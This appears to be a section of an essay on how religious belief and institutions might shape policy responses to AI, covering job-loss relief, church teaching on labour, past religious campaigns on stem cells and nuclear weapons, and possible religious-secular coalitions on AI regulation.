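A more religious public might want the state to do less for people who lose work to AI. In *Religion and Preferences for Social Insurance*, Scheve and Stasavage (2006) found that religious people want less social insurance, which is state protection against misfortunes such as unemployment. According to a summary by the political scientist Lee Savage, they argue that the church gives believers psychological benefits that substitute for what the state provides. A clerk who expects her faith to help her through a layoff, even without money from her church, has less to dread and so is less willing to pay taxes for unemployment benefits.

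Scheve and Stasavage compared countries and used surveys of individuals in several countries. Neither comparison shows whether becoming religious changes someone's views. The link between countries could also run the other way, because generous benefits may reduce churchgoing. *The Political Economy of Beliefs* cites several studies in which government welfare reduced both churchgoing and church charity.

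Stegmueller, Scheepers and colleagues offer a different explanation of why believers might oppose redistribution in *Support for Redistribution in Western Europe*. European states fought the churches for generations as they took over schooling and poor relief. Believers may therefore want to help the poor but object to a secular state doing it, especially when benefits are a legal right regardless of whether the recipient deserves them. The researchers proposed to test whether opposition to redistribution goes with frequent churchgoing, as the insurance argument implies, or with simply identifying as Catholic or Protestant, which would support their explanation.

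If believers feel that faith already protects them, they would resist paying for any form of relief after AI layoffs. But if they mainly distrust the secular state, they might support a large relief program run by congregations.

The abuse scandals in the American Catholic Church allow a rough test of whether religion replaces state insurance, because they hurt the Church for reasons unrelated to anyone's views on welfare. If it does, people in the worst-affected places should have wanted more from the state. Dills and Hernández-Julián (2013), in *Religiosity and State Welfare*, found that people there instead said they wanted less government provision of social services. But they also voted more for Democrats, which fits the theory, and welfare spending per person rose, though not by enough to replace the lost Catholic charity.

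Other researchers doubt that religion has much effect on support for redistribution. A study summarized in PsyPost's *religious affiliation has no effect on support for redistributive policies* found that most differences between religious groups disappeared after controlling for other characteristics. The two that remained were tiny, and both were the opposite of what Scheve and Stasavage found: black Protestants were more supportive of taxing the rich, and evangelicals were more supportive of raising the minimum wage. Arikan and Ben-Nun Bloom (2019) try to reconcile the conflicting findings using data from the World Values Survey. They argue that belief and religious social life affect people's views differently, and that the effects depend on how generous a country's welfare state already is.

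I expect any effect of religion on support for AI relief to be small, and the people most likely to turn to religion because of layoffs would also have a strong reason to want benefits. Suppose losing a job makes someone 20 points more likely to support a basic income, and joining a church makes them 5 points less likely. A laid-off clerk who joins a church would still be 15 points more likely to support it than before the layoff. The effect of religion would be clearer among people who kept their jobs and became religious out of fear, since they would have no job loss to offset it.

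Congregations could not replace the state. *The Political Economy of Beliefs* reports that religious participation in the United States smooths about 35% of income shocks. At that rate, a family whose income fell by $1,000 a month would still have to absorb $650 of the loss, and more if other members of its congregation had also lost their jobs.

### Religious teaching on work

Religious leaders often call for more help for workers than their members favor in surveys. In the encyclical *Rerum Novarum* (1891), Pope Leo XIII defended workers' rights to earn a living wage and to form associations. In *Laborem Exercens* (1981), John Paul II put labor before capital and called unemployment benefits a moral duty. Leo XIV has said he took his name partly because Leo XIII responded to the first great industrial revolution and the Church now faces another in AI.

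American Protestants have a similar tradition. In 1908, the main Protestant churches adopted a "social creed" that called for protecting workers from sudden industrial change, a description that fits AI layoffs fairly well. Islam requires Muslims who can afford it to give part of their wealth, usually 2.5% a year, to the poor and certain other recipients. Some governments, including Pakistan's, collect this money, so they already have a religious system for transferring income.

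These teachings favor workers but don't settle which policy would serve them best. Catholic teaching treats work as good in itself, so it fits a jobs program or a shorter working week more easily than a basic income for people who never work again. Yet during the pandemic in 2020, Pope Francis suggested considering a universal basic wage. The Church also teaches subsidiarity, the principle that larger bodies should not take over what smaller ones can do. A Catholic politician can cite subsidiarity to oppose a national program or *Laborem Exercens* to support one.

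### When governments block new knowledge

Religious voters might also want to slow the technology itself. *Forbidden Fruits* (Bénabou, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2022) presents a mathematical model of when a government would do this for them. In the model, some scientific discoveries raise productivity but weaken belief by contradicting religious doctrine. The government can let such a discovery spread or pay to suppress it. The church can spend resources adapting its doctrine so that belief survives.

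Countries in the model tend to settle into one of three patterns. In the "Western European" pattern, science advances freely, faith declines and the state spends heavily on transfers. In the "theocratic" pattern, the government suppresses threatening ideas, so knowledge stagnates and the church has no need to adapt. The "American" pattern lies between them, with free science, adaptable churches, low taxes and some legal favors for religion. In a simulation, a country with the American pattern had a 20% chance per generation of moving in a theocratic direction, but only a 5% chance of reaching the point where the government blocks discoveries. Bénabou and his colleagues call these figures illustrative.

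Inequality enters the model through coalitions. These numbers for a country of 100 voters satisfy its assumptions about the size of each group:

| Group | Voters | What they want from the state |
|---|---|---|
| Religious poor | 45 | Transfers, or support for religion if their faith is strong |
| Religious rich | 30 | Low taxes, with some support for religion if their faith is strong |
| Secular poor | 15 | Transfers |
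| Secular rich | 10 | Low taxes |

The religious poor decide who governs. They join the secular poor if their faith is weak, and these 60 voters choose high transfers. If their faith is strong, they join the religious rich instead, and those 75 voters choose lower taxes and support for religion. The religious rich therefore gain from keeping the poor devout. The more unequal incomes are, the more the religious rich would lose in taxes if the religious poor switched sides. They may therefore suppress a discovery that would weaken faith, even though it would have made them richer.

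AI upheaval would have two opposing effects in this model. If fear strengthened the faith of the poor, they would be more likely to side with the religious rich, and transfers would fall. But greater inequality makes transfers more attractive to the poor, so they would need stronger faith to stay in that alliance. We can't tell from the model alone which effect would be larger.

AI also may not belong in the model. A program that writes software does not contradict scripture, and if Jackson and colleagues are right that automation weakens religion, it does so by making prayer seem less useful. A government that wanted to protect faith would have more reason to restrict chatbots that give spiritual advice than ones that do bookkeeping. The model also treats believers as caring about AI only if it threatens their faith, and not about justice or safety, which leaves out most of what Leo XIV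 has asked for.

The evidence behind the model comes from patents. Bénabou and colleagues found that countries where the share of people calling themselves religious was 10 percentage points higher had about a fifth fewer patents per person, after controlling for income, education, population and several other differences. The pattern also appears among American states, but not among formerly communist countries, and the researchers make "no claim of causal identification". Patents measure how much people invent, so they are only weak evidence of what governments forbid. Saudi Arabia, which is very religious and has founded a national AI company, shows that a state can protect doctrine and still pursue AI.

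### Fear and the authority of religious leaders

Fear could also strengthen religious leaders without changing anyone's view of a policy. The best evidence comes from medieval Italy, where many northern and central cities replaced their feudal rulers with self-governing communes between 1000 and 1300. Some of those rulers were bishops and others were secular lords. *Earthquakes, Religion, and Transition to Self-Government in Italian Cities* (Belloc, Drago and Galbiati, 2015) tests whether earthquakes, which people took as signs of God's anger, delayed the change in 121 of these cities.

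Earthquakes delayed cities from becoming self-governing communes, but only where a bishop ruled. In the five years after an earthquake, the yearly chance of becoming a commune fell by 0.85 percentage points more in bishops' cities than in other cities, enough to bring it to about zero. Tremors that caused no damage seem to have had the same effect, so poverty and destruction are unlikely to explain it. Bishops' cities also built and decorated more churches after earthquakes. The delay ended within ten years.

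The result depends heavily on the earthquake of 1117, which accounts for 92 of the 274 cases in which an earthquake hit a city. Only 24 of those 92 cities appear in the surviving records of the earthquake. Belloc and colleagues inferred that the other 68 were hit based on their location. Without that earthquake, the estimate falls to 0.26 points and is no longer statistically significant.

The bishops already governed, and fear helped them stay in power a little longer. The nearest modern parallel is a state like Iran, where an AI disaster might strengthen the clerics who already rule. In a democracy, a frightened public could at most give more weight to what clergy say, probably for a few years. That could be long enough to pass a law, which can stay in force after the fear has faded.

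### Two earlier campaigns

American churches have tried to restrict powerful technologies before. Two of their campaigns ended very differently.

| | Embryonic stem cells, from 2001 | Nuclear weapons, 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand** | No federal money for research that destroys human embryos | No first use, no attacks on civilians, a halt to new weapons |
| **Religious supporters** | Catholic bishops, many evangelicals | Catholic bishops, many mainline Protestants |
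| **Other allies** | Anti-abortion groups | The movement to freeze nuclear arsenals, many scientists and doctors |
| **Main opponents** | Scientists, patients' groups, some anti-abortion Republicans | The Reagan administration, many conservative Christians |
| **Outcome** | Federal limits from 2001 to 2009 | No change in American nuclear strategy |

Researchers hoped that stem cells from embryos would lead to treatments for diseases such as Parkinson's. In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding to cell lines that already existed. According to Bénabou and colleagues, he owed his election in large part to religious conservatives, and he justified the limits by citing the sacredness of all human life. He later used his first veto to stop Congress from loosening them. The limits lasted until President Obama lifted them in 2009, although polls in those years generally found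 that most Americans supported the research.

Opponents of embryonic stem cell research won limits on federal funding because they asked for something narrow that one sympathetic president could grant. But the research continued, because private funding stayed legal and California's voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research in 2004. A similar restriction would affect AI even less, because companies pay for most of the leading models. The federal government could instead put pressure on those companies by refusing to buy systems that fail certain tests. Campaigners against AI would also lack an objection as clear as the destruction of an embryo, because most believers wouldn't see training a larger model as crossing a moral line.

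The American Catholic bishops' campaign on nuclear weapons looks more like today's campaign on AI. It took place during a race with a foreign rival, many experts supported it, and much of the public was afraid. In May 1983, the bishops voted 238 to 9 to adopt a letter, *The Challenge of Peace*, which accepted nuclear deterrence only as a temporary step toward disarmament.

The next day, the House of Representatives passed a resolution in favor of a freeze, but the Senate rejected the idea. The bishops deserve little credit for the House vote, because the freeze movement had been growing for years. The United States never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and it began deploying new missiles in Europe that November. A 1987 treaty eliminated those missiles, but the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, did much more to bring it about than the American bishops did.

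President Reagan had religious allies too. Two months before the bishops' vote, he urged the National Association of Evangelicals to oppose the freeze. A president who wanted to build AI quickly could make a similar appeal, since some evangelical leaders already support rapid development. The churches have one advantage today because private companies build AI, whereas only governments build nuclear weapons, and a company may care more than an army does about offending its customers and staff.

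These campaigns differ in too many ways to establish a rule, but the demand that succeeded was easy for the politician to grant, while the one that failed would have required the government to change its strategy toward a rival. Age limits for chatbots would also be easy to grant, whereas an international halt to superintelligence would require a similar change in strategy.

### Backlash

Churches may lose members over political fights, even those they win. The share of American adults with no religion rose from 7% in 1987 to 20% in 2012. Like Inglehart, Hout and Fischer (2014) argue in *Explaining Why More Americans Have No Religious Preference* that religion's alliance with conservative politics drove people away, mainly liberals and young people whose ties to religion were already weak.

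The rise followed political lines closely:

| Political views | Rise in share with no religion, 1987–2012 |
|---|---|
| Liberal | 18 points |
| Slightly liberal | 14 points |
| Moderate | 11 points |
| Slightly conservative | 8 points |
| Conservative | 3 points |

Hout and Fischer also used surveys that questioned the same people more than once, and concluded that political identity probably changed religious identity, rather than people leaving religion first and becoming liberal afterwards. They found almost no sign that a loss of belief explained the trend.

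Backlash explains only part of the growth in the share of people with no religion. In their earlier research, they attributed about 3 of the 7 points of growth up to 2000 to backlash and another 3 to generational replacement. Over the whole period to 2012, the share rose by only about 4 points within each generation, compared with 13 points in the whole population. Backlash may account for more than those 4 points, because politics may also have kept young people from ever joining a church.

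This seems to conflict with Bentzen's finding that faith-based initiatives increased churchgoing. Both can be true if political religion attracts some people and repels others. The country would then be more divided over religion, but not much more or less religious on average.

A church campaign for caution on AI should cause less backlash than one against abortion, because most voters in both parties want caution. A liberal Catholic who dislikes the bishops' position on abortion may welcome their position on chatbots. The backlash could grow if one party made AI restrictions its own cause, or if churches put AI into the same bills and sermons as disputes over sexuality.

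People who left churches over politics would probably keep their opinions about AI, so their leaving would hardly change public support for regulation. But the churches would lose volunteers and donations, and politicians would have less reason to listen to them.

### Where religious and secular groups could agree

Groups can support the same bill for different reasons, and on some AI policies their reasons already lead to the same place.

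| Policy | Religious reason | Secular reason | Where they might still disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on companion chatbots for children | Parents should guide a child's moral and spiritual life | Children's mental health | Whether parents can opt out, and whether religious chatbots are exempt |
| Human control over the use of force | A machine cannot answer morally for a death | Errors, escalation and legal responsibility | How much control is enough in a fast-moving battle |
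| No legal personhood for AI | Only God creates souls | Companies should not escape liability | What to do if evidence of machine experience grows |

**Child protection** is probably the easiest, because it requires little of most adults and both parties have supported it. The groups could still disagree about details. For example, a secular child-safety group might want the law to cover every chatbot that forms an emotional bond with a child, including a church's chatbot that offers prayer and encouragement.

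**Human control** of AI weapons has support from the pope, many arms-control groups and some soldiers. The main obstacle is governments that expect to fight a war, and believers may side with their government if they feel their country is threatened. A civilian version, such as a right to have a person review an AI's decision about a loan or a benefit, would avoid that problem.

**Legal personhood** for AI may become more divisive. Idaho and Utah, which have large Latter-day Saint populations, already deny AI legal personhood by law, though that doesn't show religion was the reason. Today a secular lawyer who worries about liability and a pastor who worries about souls can both oppose personhood for AI. If scientists found good evidence that some AI systems could suffer, the lawyer might accept limited protections for them that kept companies liable. The pastor would have to reject the evidence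 or revise his theology, the kind of doctrinal adaptation that Bénabou and colleagues describe.

Other policies would split the coalition from the start. Clinics already use AI to help choose embryos for IVF. The Catholic Church rejects IVF altogether, while many secular supporters of AI regulation would want only to make the software accurate and fair. The two sides would also disagree about what chatbots should say about abortion, sexuality or assisted dying. A religious group may want answers that present its teaching with respect, and a secular group may see those answers as harmful advice.

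Religious groups would disagree with each other about income support as much as they would with secular groups. A Catholic labor activist and a secular union could campaign together for a national jobs program, while a conservative evangelical might prefer tax relief for church charities.

Religious and secular people have signed a call to halt the development of superintelligence, but enforcing a halt would probably require an international body with the power to inspect companies. The pope might welcome such a body, but Christians who fear a world government would probably oppose it.
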